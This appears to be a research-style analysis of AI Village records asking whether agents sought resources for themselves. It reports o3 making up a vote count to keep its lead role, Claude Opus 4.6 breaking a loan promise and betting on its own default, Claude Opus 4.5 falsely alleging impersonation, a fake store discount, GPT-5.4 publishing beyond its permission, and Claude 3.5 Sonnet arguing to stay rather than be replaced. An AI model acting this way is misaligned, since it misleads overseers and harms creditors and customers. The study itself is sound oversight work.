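There is little evidence about the OnlyFans attempt. Tekofsky mentions it only in a joking clause about viewers who "inspired" it, and doesn't say which agent was involved or what happened. Subscribers pay OnlyFans creators, mostly for sexual content, so a working page could have brought in money. But the attempt is evidence that the agents were suggestible. It would be evidence that an agent sought money for itself only if the agent had kept working on the page after the viewers lost interest.

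Two entries are unresolved because each is missing a fact. The "@monadguy" login could count as acquisition if the account's owner had not agreed to it, and the offer of one SOL could count if Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a wallet address that an agent controlled.

#### An easy case: the YouTube channel

The supporter Minuteandone proposed the video channel, which was an ordinary way to get the publicity the campaign needed. GPT-5.4 controlled the channel through a Google account the operators provided. The videos were public and had links below them.

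Only GPT-5.4's later use of YouTube raises the question of whether it kept a resource for itself. AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* describes the agent making ten explainer videos for YouTube in a single day in May 2026, after the fundraiser had closed. The agent judged them not good enough, then spent days polishing one more video and never uploaded it. AI Digest does not specify which channel the ten videos went to. If GPT-5.4 used the campaign's channel, it kept using something it had gained for the charity, but no one has reported that the free videos brought it money or access. The channel would look more like a resource GPT-5.4 wanted for itself if it had collected subscribers' money through it or hidden it from the operators.

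#### A doubtful case: the ClawPrint comments

Claude Opus 4.6's 187,270 comments on ClawPrint are harder to classify. Promotion on a platform for agents was within the goal, but the site had only 37 writers, far too few to justify that many comments, and nobody seems to have asked for so many.

Opus received no money, and it produced the comments rather than acquiring them. Whether it gained a resource may depend on whether attention counts as one. Opus wrote 99.9% of the comments on ClawPrint, a small site, and they may have brought it attention. It is unclear how many were part of the campaign, because Tekofsky published her count a month after the fundraiser ended and Opus may have written some in between. Anyone reading ClawPrint could see the comments.

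Opus's habit of producing things in bulk explains the comments better than a wish for attention, because Opus behaved the same way when it had nothing to gain. According to AI Digest's profile of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent built an online archive with 44,363 "chambers" and published 458 sections of a "Mathematical Garden" in one day. Opus described its constraint as "I can't stop building things." The profile says Opus is poor at asking whether its output serves the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later did much the same, writing 122,729 pages for a website on animal welfare.

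The conclusion would change if Opus's written reasoning connected the comments to a benefit, such as a higher rank on the site or influence over other agents. ClawPrint's other users had to deal with the large number of comments regardless of the motive.

#### Accounts that outlived the goal

Reused accounts are the most common entry in the table and the least suspicious, because an agent keeps its access from one goal to the next without doing anything. Binksmith noted that agents sometimes even forgot accounts they owned. This is weak evidence that they did not value their accounts, since a model can also lose information it has good reason to keep.

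### Contrary cases from later goals

o3 comes closest to the behaviour in question. It joined the 2025 campaign in mid-April, but the evidence comes from the next goal, when the agents were organising an event. Tekofsky describes how o3 had taken the lead and viewers urged the agents to hold an election. Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3, Claude Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was in the middle of a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay by default.

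The viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 made one up in its own favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the real count and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. o3 then gave up the position. Tekofsky writes that o3 seemed almost to be performing "baby's-first-power-seeking".

If authority over teammates counts as a resource, this episode meets most of the test's criteria. The event may have needed a coordinator, but not o3 in particular. o3 put itself forward, tried to keep the role after losing support, and misreported the vote. Authority is not money, access or an account, and the fundraiser was already over. But o3 had worked on the fundraiser, and it behaved this way within weeks of it.

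o3 also claimed things it did not have. It insisted that it owned a phone the whole team could rely on, and that a Claude Opus agent's account with the survey service Typeform belonged to it. Tekofsky does not report that o3 took over the Typeform account. Its habit of inventing details and then forgetting that it had invented them explains the phone well. It explains the pattern as a whole less well, because the mistakes kept putting o3 at the centre.

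AI Digest's count of who gave instructions to whom is consistent with this. AI Digest found that o3 gave about 0.3 more instructions an hour than it received. Only o4-mini had a higher figure, and it was in the Village for a single day. The other agents agreed to 96% of o3's requests.

o3's control of the donation tracker during the fundraiser does not look like hoarding, since it later gave two teammates editing rights.

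Other later cases are milder. GPT-5.4 once published a code repository when it had permission for only a single upload, and then acknowledged it. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay a loan of play money, though its assigned goal at the time was to accumulate that money. Gemini 2.5 Pro published a "plea for help" after spending days believing it was trapped. The agent was misclicking, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, though the plea's title sounds like an attempt to escape.

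Some agents later showed more restraint. GPT-5.4 refused to invent a date of birth when Pinterest required one, and it declined to post on behalf of teammates because their outreach approvals didn't cover it. While building its animal welfare site, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every offer that involved links to other sites or merchandise notices in its page footers, according to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Links from other sites can raise a page in search results, and Bing had indexed only a tiny fraction of the site's pages, so the agent may have turned down offers that would have served its own goal.

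### "None documented" and "none occurred"

The operators' reports and the agent profiles document no case in either campaign of an agent seeking money, access or accounts for itself. Kozobarich, who followed the Village from outside, does not describe one either. An agent could still have done so without it being reported, depending on who was looking and what they were looking for.

The operators' search for lies shows that a behavior can occur even when an initial report finds no cases of it. Tekofsky's first report found no stated intention to lie. The operators then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from 2025. Tekofsky reports that they found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

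That review looked for deception, so it could have missed an agent that opened a spare account and described it accurately. It also predates the 2026 campaign.

Another study used 17 months of Village logs, which span both campaigns, to check whether agents had done what they reported doing. Its author, Claude Fable 5.1, was itself a Village agent. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes how that agent and another, Kimi K3, rated samples of these reports without seeing each other's ratings. Their agreement was good (a kappa of about 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), and they found no report that the logs contradicted.

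This is consistent with the 64 fabrications, because they are so rare that a modest sample can easily contain none. It is also weak evidence about hidden accounts, because an agent that opens an account and never mentions it has made no report to check.

AI Digest's own summaries could also miss new accounts. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* says that the model that wrote the summaries of each day, agent and goal had no access to what happened inside the agents' computer sessions. The agents open accounts during those sessions, so the model could report a new account only if it was mentioned elsewhere, such as in the chat.

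The finding is therefore better supported for money than for accounts. The donation platforms held and recorded the money, but no similar control limited how many accounts an agent could open with its Google address. An account that was opened and never used would leave little trace outside the transcripts.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal to be replaced

One incident from the 2025 campaign concerns an agent's continued operation, so the five questions do not fit it well. A viewer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it would like an upgrade to Claude 3.7. According to AI Digest, it replied, "I'm comfortable continuing as Claude 3.5 Sonnet." The agent mentioned the team's good working relationships and said it had been able to "contribute meaningfully to our fundraising mission as I am." Tekofsky adds that it promised to do better and grow as a person. The operators still replaced it on 24 April.

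The viewer proposed replacing it with a model already on the team that was doing the same kinds of work more successfully.

Read literally, the reply expresses a preference for staying in operation. Some laboratory evidence makes that reading plausible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and earlier models argued for their continued existence when they faced replacement in fictional test scenarios. Opus 4 was especially likely to do this when its successor did not share its values, though it strongly preferred ethical means. But those scenarios threatened the model with replacement, while this viewer only asked a question and had no power to replace anyone.

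The reply also has the form of an instrumental argument, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet should stay because staying helps the mission. The argument had some basis, since every new model had to start from scratch. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stuck in loops by mid-April, and the campaign probably benefited from replacing it.

The second reading is that the agent was role-playing. It had a job and colleagues, and when someone asked whether it wanted to make way for a better worker, it answered as a conscientious employee might. Its talk of working relationships and personal growth fits this reading well. Language models are trained on many such conversations. The same tendency to play a role may explain why o1 refused, as if out of discretion, to name philanthropists who did not exist.

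A third possibility is that the agent was eager to please. It may have taken the question as a complaint about its work, since its promise to do better sounds like an answer to criticism. This explains the promise better than the refusal, because an agent that only wanted to please the viewer could have accepted the upgrade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have turned down the upgrade the same way it turned down other requests, such as playing Arkanoid or writing controversial tweets, by steering the conversation back to the fundraiser.

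The reply seems most likely to have been role-play mixed with the agent's usual loyalty to the mission, though a single reply is not enough to be sure. The agent's later actions are better evidence. AI Digest lists five computer sessions from the agent's last 22 minutes of recorded work on 23 April. Three have "before transition" in the title, so the agent seems to have known that a change was coming. It used the five sessions to share the fundraising links and check the donation totals. AI Digest reports no attempt to appeal to the operators, copy its files elsewhere or obstruct its successor.

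Other agents also left without resisting. Like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote guides and a farewell letter, o3 prepared for its departure. AI Digest lists o3's last session as "Rebuild final handoff tarball" (a tarball is a single file that bundles others). This preparation matters somewhat more in o3's case because it looked after the team's access tokens and could have made itself hard to replace.

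GPT-4o even gave up running time while it was still on the team. In his launch post, Binksmith describes it pausing itself for a few seconds, then for a minute, and then, one day, for 12 hours as soon as the Village went live, so it missed the whole session. Evidence from other models doesn't show what Claude 3.5 Sonnet wanted, but it makes a general drive to keep running look less likely.

### Drifting, waiting and writing documents

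The agents more often gathered too few resources than too many. In 2025, starting around Day 13, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck on a press release. It noticed that it was repeating itself but carried on. o1 spent six days trying to send one email with a PDF attached. According to AI Digest, when somebody asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most effective of the group, to update Twitter, it spent three computer sessions planning the update before posting anything.

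The 2026 agents had fewer technical problems but found other ways to spend their time. Tekofsky describes GPT-5.4 repeatedly searching the Village's history to monitor it, which she compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new tasks. Kimi K2.6 sometimes just waited. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* recounts that the agent published six essays on ClawPrint for the fundraiser, then another admitting that donations had not increased in seven hours.

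The agents put much of their effort into proving that the campaign was honest. Kozobarich reports that they adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment route and need not trust the agents. She thinks they worked more on building and promoting these checks than on reaching potential donors. She also noticed that they hesitated to create social media accounts. This suggests that they weren't collecting accounts for their own sake, although the outreach rule may partly explain their hesitation.

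Periods without an assigned goal are a better test, because an agent's task can't explain what it gathers then. After the 2025 campaign, the agents had two unsupervised days, when they drafted a final report and began planning a project called "One-Million-Reach", according to AI Digest. The name suggests that they wanted a very large audience, which would be the closest they came to seeking influence on their own initiative, but AI Digest does not explain what the audience was for. On their holiday the following week, they wrote a 160-sentence science fiction story and started planning an event to celebrate another story.

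In later free weeks the agents played 2048, wrote newsletters, made generative art and built a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day. AI Digest's summaries of these weeks are a few lines long, so they could easily leave out an agent getting a minor account. But AI Digest would probably have mentioned an agent that spent its free week trying to get money.

This counts against a strong drive to acquire resources in these particular agents, but it is a weak objection to Omohundro's argument, which is about systems that plan well enough to serve their goals. One agent reported the same unfinished press release for days, and we can't infer from its behavior what a better planner would do.

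The 2026 agents are a fairer test because they could build and publish almost anything they thought of. Even so, they overlooked resources that the fundraiser clearly needed. GPT-5.4 could have opened its YouTube channel on the first day of the campaign, but did so only after a supporter suggested it.

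## What agents did when they held a balance themselves

In both charity campaigns, platforms such as JustGiving held the donations, so the agents had no money to keep. For two other Village goals, the operators told agents to grow the balances in accounts the agents ran themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, which had set up the main donation page in April 2026, spent that summer trading play money on a prediction site. It borrowed ten times its starting balance, promised to repay the loan and then refused. A year earlier, four agents ran competing merchandise stores with real customers.

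These cases are more relevant than the fundraisers to worries about AIs controlling resources, because the agents could spend or withhold the money they had. But the operators had asked them to increase it, so an agent that kept its money may just have been following instructions.

### The Manifold loan

On Manifold, users bet on future events with a play currency called mana, written Ṁ. They buy YES or NO shares in a question, and the winning shares pay out when the question is settled. Until then the mana is tied up unless the user sells the shares, possibly at a loss. Users can also send each other managrams, which are messages with at least Ṁ10 attached.

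When the operators gave each agent its own goal in July 2026, they told Opus 4.6 to maximise its mana on Manifold. It started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000 from a user called Bayesian, according to AI Digest. Claude Opus 4.5 relayed the loan because Manifold users could write to it on Substack, where its own goal was to gain subscribers.

AI Digest later published an account called *The Ṁ5,000 Loan*. According to its subtitle, the lender was a stranger and the borrower bet everything on tennis. The bets were on Jannik Sinner. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction by the outside observer floomf2653 from the Village's public recordings, reports that Opus 4.6 had hallucinated that Sinner had won two Grand Slam titles.

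On 5 August, Opus 4.6 wrote, "I absolutely intend to repay." The table covers the next two days, using floomf2653's approximate Pacific times. GLM-5.2 was another Village agent whose goal was to look after the other agents' wellbeing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August, 11:51 am | Opus 4.6 notes that the loan is due the next day and considers selling its Sinner shares at a loss |
| 1:55 pm | Opus 4.5 asks three Manifold users to send money; immediately afterwards, someone takes mana from Opus 4.6's account |
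| 2:24 pm | One of the three, crthpl, asks through Opus 4.5 for all of Opus 4.6's mana to go to Bayesian; Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message |
| 3:16 pm | GLM-5.2 warns Opus 4.6 that crthpl is repeating the demand by managram |
| 3:24 pm | GLM-5.2 sees a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign"; Opus 4.6 has by now repaid Ṁ100 |
| 3:57 pm | Opus 4.6 changes "IGNORE ALL SPAM" in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
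| 7 August, 12:07 pm | Opus 4.6 says it will send Bayesian nothing, even if another user supplies the full amount |

A thief got into Opus 4.6's Manifold account using an access token that the agent had left in a file anyone could read. AI Digest reports that the thief took Ṁ1,765 and that Opus 4.6 got it back. The theft was apparently a "white hat" hack, meant to expose a weakness rather than profit from it.

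Manifold users then sent Opus 4.6 more mana. JimAusman sent Ṁ5,000, and dozens of others sent Ṁ10 each. By the morning of 7 August the balance was over Ṁ5,800, according to a draft post by three of the agents, which floomf2653 quotes.

So Opus 4.6 could probably have paid. It objected that sending Ṁ5,150 would "gut my balance", but it would have had about Ṁ650 left, more than it started with. The Ṁ100 is the only repayment floomf2653 mentions, and AI Digest mentions none.

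Opus 4.6 also bought NO shares in a market that Manifold users had opened on whether it would repay. The shares would pay out if it defaulted, and it could decide the outcome itself, so the bet gave it another reason not to repay. AI Digest doesn't report the size of the bet or exactly when Opus 4.6 made it.

Opus 4.6 was not a successful trader. It built a bot to place a daily bet and keep up its streak on the site, but it did not build a ledger of its trades. It finished with Ṁ44.25 in cash and about 45 unsettled bets.

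#### Where the accounts differ

AI Digest says the hacker stole Ṁ1,765, which does not obviously fit floomf2653's statement that the hacker took "most of its mana". Both could be right if floomf2653 meant the mana that Opus 4.6 could spend immediately, since most of its money was tied up in bets.

The amount of the debt is also uncertain. If Ṁ5,150 was what remained after the Ṁ100 payment, the interest was Ṁ250, or 5% of the loan; if it was the whole debt, the interest was Ṁ150, or 3%. Another user, aydi, mentioned Ṁ5,065 in a message that morning. Neither AI Digest nor floomf2653 gives the date of the loan, which must have been made between July and 5 August.

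floomf2653 once dates GLM-5.2's monitoring to 5 August, but this looks like a slip, because the recording linked there is from 6 August and the monitoring was a response to the theft.

The disagreement about the gifts of mana is more important. The agents' draft describes users "spontaneously" restoring the balance after the attack, as an act of community repair. floomf2653 points out that users had to pay Ṁ10 to send any message, and that they used these messages to tell Opus 4.6 to repay the loan. JimAusman sent Ṁ5,000 with the same request. If floomf2653 is right, Opus 4.6 kept money that people had given it to pay its debt, which is worse than failing to repay a loan it had lost on tennis.

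### Why Opus 4.6 refused

#### The assigned goal

On 7 August, Opus 4.6 explained its refusal by saying that repaying would "directly contradict my goal", which was to have as much mana as possible. Read literally, that goal was a reason to keep borrowed mana and bet on the default, and Opus 4.6 did both.

But it had the same goal when it promised to repay, and on 6 August, when it considered selling shares at a loss to do so. The goal therefore does not explain why it changed its mind. The goal did not clearly require a refusal either. aydi had offered to cover the payment, so repaying would have cost Opus 4.6 little or nothing. Other users suggested ways to profit from repaying, such as buying YES in the market on its own repayment and then paying. A careful maximiser would at least have compared these offers with the value of defaulting, and might also have wanted to be able to borrow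 again.

Another agent with the same goal, Sol, never got into this position. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes it turning down a loan from a Manifold spectator. Sol kept a public ledger, counted the site's bonuses as "funding, not profit", and ended with Ṁ1,515.47 in realised trading profit. This suggests that an instruction to maximise mana does not by itself lead an agent to default on a loan. It is only one comparison, though, and Sol may have had no particular objection to debt, since it turned down nearly everything it was offered.

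#### The memory note

floomf2653 puts the real decision at 3:57 pm on 6 August, when Opus 4.6 edited its memory. Before then, its written reasoning showed that it meant to pay. Afterwards, no argument or offer worked.

This is plausible, because each later session began with an instruction to ignore pressure about the loan. A reminder from Bayesian, an offer from aydi and a threat from a scammer would all have looked the same to the agent. Unlike the old line about ignoring spam, this instruction applied to people the agent owed money to.

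The note does not fully explain what Opus 4.6 did. Opus 4.6 wrote the note, so it may record a decision the agent had already made. It contained an instruction to ignore requests, but no statement that the debt did not count and no reason to bet on a default. When Opus 4.6 refused the next day, it talked about its goal and its balance.

#### Encouragement from GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 called the messages "pressure" about half an hour before Opus 4.6 did in its memory. GLM-5.2 also classed them under "Pattern 14", the agents' label for social engineering, and told Opus 4.6 that it had "already held the line". floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2 saw a real theft and then treated every later message as part of the attack, including reasonable requests from people who were owed money or had bet on repayment. floomf2653 also thinks Opus 4.6 would not have refused without GLM-5.2's support.

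That is probably too strong. At 2:24 pm, before either of GLM-5.2's warnings, Opus 4.6 had already refused to send its mana based only on a relayed message, which was sensible half an hour after a theft. GLM-5.2 advised it to check before doing anything irreversible and not to send mana to Bayesian, but in the messages floomf2653 quotes, GLM-5.2 did not tell it to keep the money for good.

The other agents adopted GLM-5.2's account, however. On 7 August, Opus 4.5 looked at its chat with aydi and found its own message asking for everything to go to Bayesian. It had told the other two users that Opus 4.6 wanted to deal with them directly, but had forgotten to tell aydi. The message no longer fitted the agents' story of a pressure campaign, so Opus 4.5 concluded that somebody had impersonated it and said so publicly, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*. GLM-5.2 accepted the claim as another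 case of Pattern 14. Opus 4.5 also wrote a Substack post that presented the refusal as an AI standing firm against public pressure.

Kozobarich describes the same tendency elsewhere in the Village. Agents start to treat agreement among themselves as evidence, and they once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting.

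#### Weighing the explanations

The three explanations are compatible. The goal best explains why Opus 4.6 kept the mana and bet against itself, while the memory note and GLM-5.2's warnings best explain why it changed its mind that afternoon. Knowing when Opus 4.6 placed the NO bet would help distinguish between the explanations. If it placed the bet before 3:24 pm, it was already planning to profit from a default before GLM-5.2 described a pressure campaign.

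On a day set aside for reflection, Opus 4.6 wrote that it had refused flatly and had bet NO "for profit". This explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Opus 4.6 had recovered the episode from the Village's history and was interpreting a record much as an outsider would. On the same day, another agent, Claude Opus 5, checked Opus 4.6's claim that its markets had been slow to settle. The claim was wrong, and so was Opus 4.6's first correction.

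### Assigned money goals and self-chosen acquisition

These explanations could all be true even if Opus 4.6 was not seeking money for its own sake. The operators had set increasing mana as the goal. Under the five-question test, acquiring resources beyond the task would have meant something such as pursuing dollars or extra accounts, or continuing to pursue mana after the goal ended. AI Digest reports no such behavior. Opus 4.6 also had only Ṁ44.25 in cash left to keep.

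Omohundro predicted that agents would seek resources even when their goals have nothing to do with resources. Opus 4.6 borrowed Ṁ5,000 to earn more, which resembles that behaviour, but earning mana was its goal, so its conduct cannot show whether it would have sought mana while pursuing some other goal.

The case does show that an agent with an assigned money goal can break a promise to somebody outside the task. Bayesian lost money whether the agent was greedy, obedient or confused. Similarly, an agent told to raise as much as possible in a fundraiser could mislead donors even if all the money went to the charity.

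### The merchandise stores

The store contest shows better what agents do with a balance once the goal is over. It began on 26 June 2025, when the operators told each agent to create its own store and said the one with the most profit would win. The agents mainly used Printful, which makes each item after a customer orders it. A store's profit on each item is the price minus Printful's charges.

According to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), Binksmith read the results from the Printful accounts and announced them on 16 July. The last column shows how many orders the agents thought they had.

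| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders the agent believed it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

The four stores made $255 in total. The agents that ran them probably could not have withdrawn this money alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that the operators had given the agents Binksmith's details for the steps where a site had to verify a person. Binksmith could also see inside the accounts. AI Digest does not report who received the payouts, but a payment service would more likely pay the verified person than an agent without a bank account.

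The agents controlled designs, prices and advertising but had little or nothing to spend. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, they had no money for paid advertisements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet believed it was running a Google Ads campaign, but the campaign never started.

No agent is known to have tried to divert or hide revenue. o3 came closest to manipulating the result when it tried to order from its own store just before the deadline, but it ran out of time before it could load any payment details. AI Digest does not say whose details o3 would have used, and using someone's card without permission would be much more serious than inflating a sales figure.

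Claude Opus 4 instead misled customers by advertising a 38.5% "mystery discount" until o3 went through the checkout and reported in an article that no such discount existed. As with the Manifold loan, an agent's pursuit of a money goal affected people outside the Village. Opus 4 also spent days announcing the rise of a dark overlord's empire, but a viewer had suggested the character, so this is weak evidence that it wanted power.

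After the contest, Binksmith told the agents that the stores would stay open and they could do what they liked with them. For two days they had balances and customers but no assigned goal. Viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size, and the agents spent much of the time trying to fix this. Claude Opus 4 thought it had succeeded, then found that its shirt was available only in 5XL. The agents also played a role-playing game, and o3 looked for a way to export its sales figures.

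As far as is known, the only plan any agent mentioned for the profits was to donate some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had blamed its browser for many of its own misclicks, wrote that it might donate its $22 to an open-source project for making browsers more stable. During the holiday, one agent, probably Gemini, looked for a project that accepted donations, but cookie pop-ups got in its way and many sites did not explain how to give. It decided to take a break from the computer.

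## What the records can and cannot show

There is no confirmed case of an agent seeking resources for itself. This is weak evidence that the agents have no tendency to do so if the records are poor, or if an agent with that tendency might not have shown it. Two short campaigns cannot rule out even a fairly strong tendency.

### Which sources to trust

The table ranks the sources from most to least reliable on what the agents did.

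| Source | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donation platforms' pages | How much money reached the charity's page | Silent on money sent anywhere else |
| Replayable screens and chat | What an agent clicked, typed and said | Too long for anyone to watch in full |
| Agents' written reasoning and memory | The reason an agent wrote down | May not be what drove the act |
| Operators' posts | How the Village worked and what its staff noticed | Staff look at a fraction of the activity |
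| AI-written summaries | Where to look | The summarising model could not see inside computer sessions |

The JustGiving and Every.org pages take priority as evidence because those platforms processed the payments and had no stake in how the agents looked. The chat is a poor record of what agents did, though it reliably records what they said. In its notes for researchers, AI Digest warns that agents misreport, especially the older models, and advises checking their claims against the screenshots. For example, GPT-4o said it had succeeded with its crypto wallet, and its screenshots would show whether a wallet existed.

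The operators' posts are the best source on the setup, such as when one model replaced another. Their general conclusions are less independent than they look. According to the *Season Recap of the Village*, the 2025 campaign produced 60 hours of footage on five channels, so the operators generated automatic summaries and drew their main observations from those. Binksmith admits there is "a great deal we ourselves don't dig into or notice".

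The AI-written summaries are the weakest evidence. AI Digest labels them as possibly inaccurate, and they leave out almost everything the agents did. For example, AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* is a short biography, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, of an agent that had by then taken 358,414 computer actions and sent 43,181 messages.

Most of the published detail about the agents' accounts comes from summaries of this kind, including the detail on both open incidents (o1's attempt to log in as "@monadguy" and Number72's offer of one SOL). These incidents are better treated as leads than as findings. The summaries also sometimes conflict with the operators' posts, as they do over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the CAPTCHA. The screenshots from that day could settle that conflict.

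### The transcript dataset

In June 2026 the operators opened the Village's stored records to researchers through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. The dataset covers the whole life of the Village, so the two fundraisers are a small part of it, and it is updated roughly every week. AI Digest lists about 1.14 million turns of computer use, each with the agent's action, the model's own messages and a link to a screenshot. It also lists about 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries.

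AI Digest reviews each request for access by hand. Applicants describe what they plan to do and agree to cite the project and report what they publish. They may not train AI systems on the data without written permission or try to identify anyone in it. The ban on identifying people rules out a study that matches donors to the viewers who had chatted with the agents.

The operators removed passwords, access keys and a few screenshots containing personal information from the release. They also left out the raw logs of calls to the models, which contain the exact prompts, although vetted researchers may get them separately. Without these logs, a researcher can see what an agent did but cannot always confirm what instructions it had at the time. A dated list of changes to the scaffold helps. Anyone comparing 2025 with 2026 needs it, because an agent that opened fewer accounts in 2026 may just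 have been following a new instruction in its prompt.

A researcher could probably check both open incidents in the surviving records. For the SOL, they would read the email to Number72 in the screenshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer sessions on 9 May 2025. A wallet's secret key should have been removed, but the address that donors pay into is not secret and would probably still be there. For "@monadguy", they would find where the handle first appears in the chat, o1's memory or o1's sessions, and see who introduced it. The file that AI Digest recommends starting with contains the chat and an outline of activity, but not the contents of the computer sessions, so searching it alone could miss the answer.

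#### What studies of the records have found

Most studies of the Village's records have been about honesty and influence. The operators' search for stated intentions to fabricate and AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* both came before the release. The latter is a guest post by two observers, unconnected to the project, who had spent many hours watching the agents. Claude Fable 5.1's check of agents' reports came later.

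Other work has found worse behaviour in the Village. A guest study treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of "compounding misalignment". According to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post from the operators' side, closer analysis concluded that despair over its tasks had pushed the agent into misaligned behaviour. The same post calls DeepSeek-V3.2 the most misaligned model in the Village because it had the highest detected rate of duping other agents. Neither finding concerns money. None of the publications listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* is a search of the fundraisers for resource acquisition, and the closest is the story of the Manifold loan. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data, so someone may yet do such a search.

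The operators came closest to addressing this question in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, written after an incident at OpenAI involving Hugging Face. Agents in an OpenAI research cluster had organised themselves into teams, and some had drifted from their assigned tasks to working for the good of the "swarm". The operators wrote that they had not seen Village agents abandon a stated goal to pursue instrumental goals for the collective. But they said the pattern "may be present in the dataset on further inspection", and that they had more data than they could process.

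### What the campaigns could not have revealed

An agent inclined to gather resources could have gone through either campaign without causing an incident. The most obvious reason is that no agent held the donations, so the total on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's page would look the same whether or not the agent wanted money for itself.

In 2025 the agents were also too weak to carry out much of a scheme, as GPT-4o's trouble with its crypto wallet showed. But they would have been bad at hiding one too, so a crude attempt would have had a fair chance of being noticed. The 2025 records mainly lack evidence about plans that needed skill.

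The agents also knew they had an audience, which may be why they corrected the $232 error so openly. Some newer models suspect that nothing around them is real, even though the Village's websites and donors are. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and quotes Gemini 3 Pro reasoning about the date "in this simulation".

The operators also steered the agents. Because of the outreach rule, the number of accounts the agents opened in 2026 is a poor guide to how many they would have opened without it.

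Viewers had a similar effect in 2025. They suggested the OnlyFans attempt, and *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that somebody got the agents to explore the connection between effective altruism and EA Sports, the video game company. Because the agents were so easy to divert, their odd behavior may reflect viewers' suggestions more than their own tendencies. Viewers may also have kept the agents too busy to try anything of their own.

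Several agents took part only briefly. GPT-4o ran for about two hours a day on nine weekdays of the campaign before GPT-4.1 replaced it. If agents seek resources only after they have built something worth keeping, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was there long enough in 2025 to show it. There was also just one copy of each model, with one memory, which Tekofsky points out makes it impossible to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of its accumulated notes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded so many supposed interface bugs during the merchandise contest that it came to expect the next misclick to be a bug too, and a copy without those notes might not have.

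The agents' written reasoning doesn't reliably show their motives, so it can't be counted on to fill these gaps. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up player numbers for the puzzle game the agents were promoting, the only explanation Tekofsky found in its reasoning was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This describes a respectable purpose but omits that the numbers were invented. An agent that opened a spare account might likewise write only "backup for outreach". Agents can also exaggerate in their memory notes, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A stated intention is good evidence when it matches what the agent then did, but the absence of a stated self-serving intention is only weak evidence that the agent had none.

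### How high the rate could be

Suppose every campaign of this kind has the same probability *p* of containing an incident, and that the two campaigns were independent. The chance of seeing none in either is (1 − *p*)². The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78

Even if 75% of campaigns went wrong, two campaigns would both be clean about 6% of the time, so two clean campaigns do not rule out a rate that high.

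Counting agents gives a bound that looks much better. Seven models took part in 2025, four from the start and three as replacements. Six took part in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, for a total of 13. If each was an independent trial, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21% per agent.

The number of agents is slightly uncertain, but this doesn't change the conclusion much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also listed DeepSeek among the collaborators in its forum appeal, although the agents outside the main team had a role-playing game to play at the time. Including DeepSeek gives 14 agents and a bound of 19%, while leaving out both DeepSeek and the two late arrivals gives 11 agents and a bound of 24%.

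The drop from 78% to 21% comes mostly from counting the same evidence by agent instead of by campaign. If each agent had a 21% chance of misbehaving, independently of the others, a campaign with six or seven agents would have about a 78% chance of at least one incident.

Both figures also assume that reviewers would have caught every incident. If they caught only half, an agent's chance of a visible incident would be *p*/2, and the bound would double to about 41%. There would be no bound for whole campaigns, because even if every campaign contained an incident, reviewers would see two clean campaigns a quarter of the time.

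One open case could change this estimate. If the "@monadguy" login turned out to be an attempt to get into a stranger's account, the count would be one incident among 13 agents. The upper bound, assuming perfect detection, would then rise from 21% to about 32%.

#### Why the agents were not independent

The agents in each campaign shared a goal, a chat, a set of operators and an audience, and they copied one another. During the event-planning goal that followed the first fundraiser, o3 hallucinated a contact list of 93 people. According to Tekofsky, every agent came to believe the list existed, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. A plan to keep money, or an objection to doing so, could spread the same way.

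The 13 models also came from only four companies. Anthropic and OpenAI made five each, Google made two and Moonshot AI made one. Models from one company share much of their training, so if one Claude model doesn't seek money for itself, the next probably won't either. Treating each company as a single trial leaves four trials and a bound of 53%. At the extreme, if all the agents in a campaign would have behaved alike, there are only two trials and the bound for an agent is 78% again. The right bound is somewhere between 21% and 78%, before any allowance for missed incidents.

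### How far a clean record should move a suspicion

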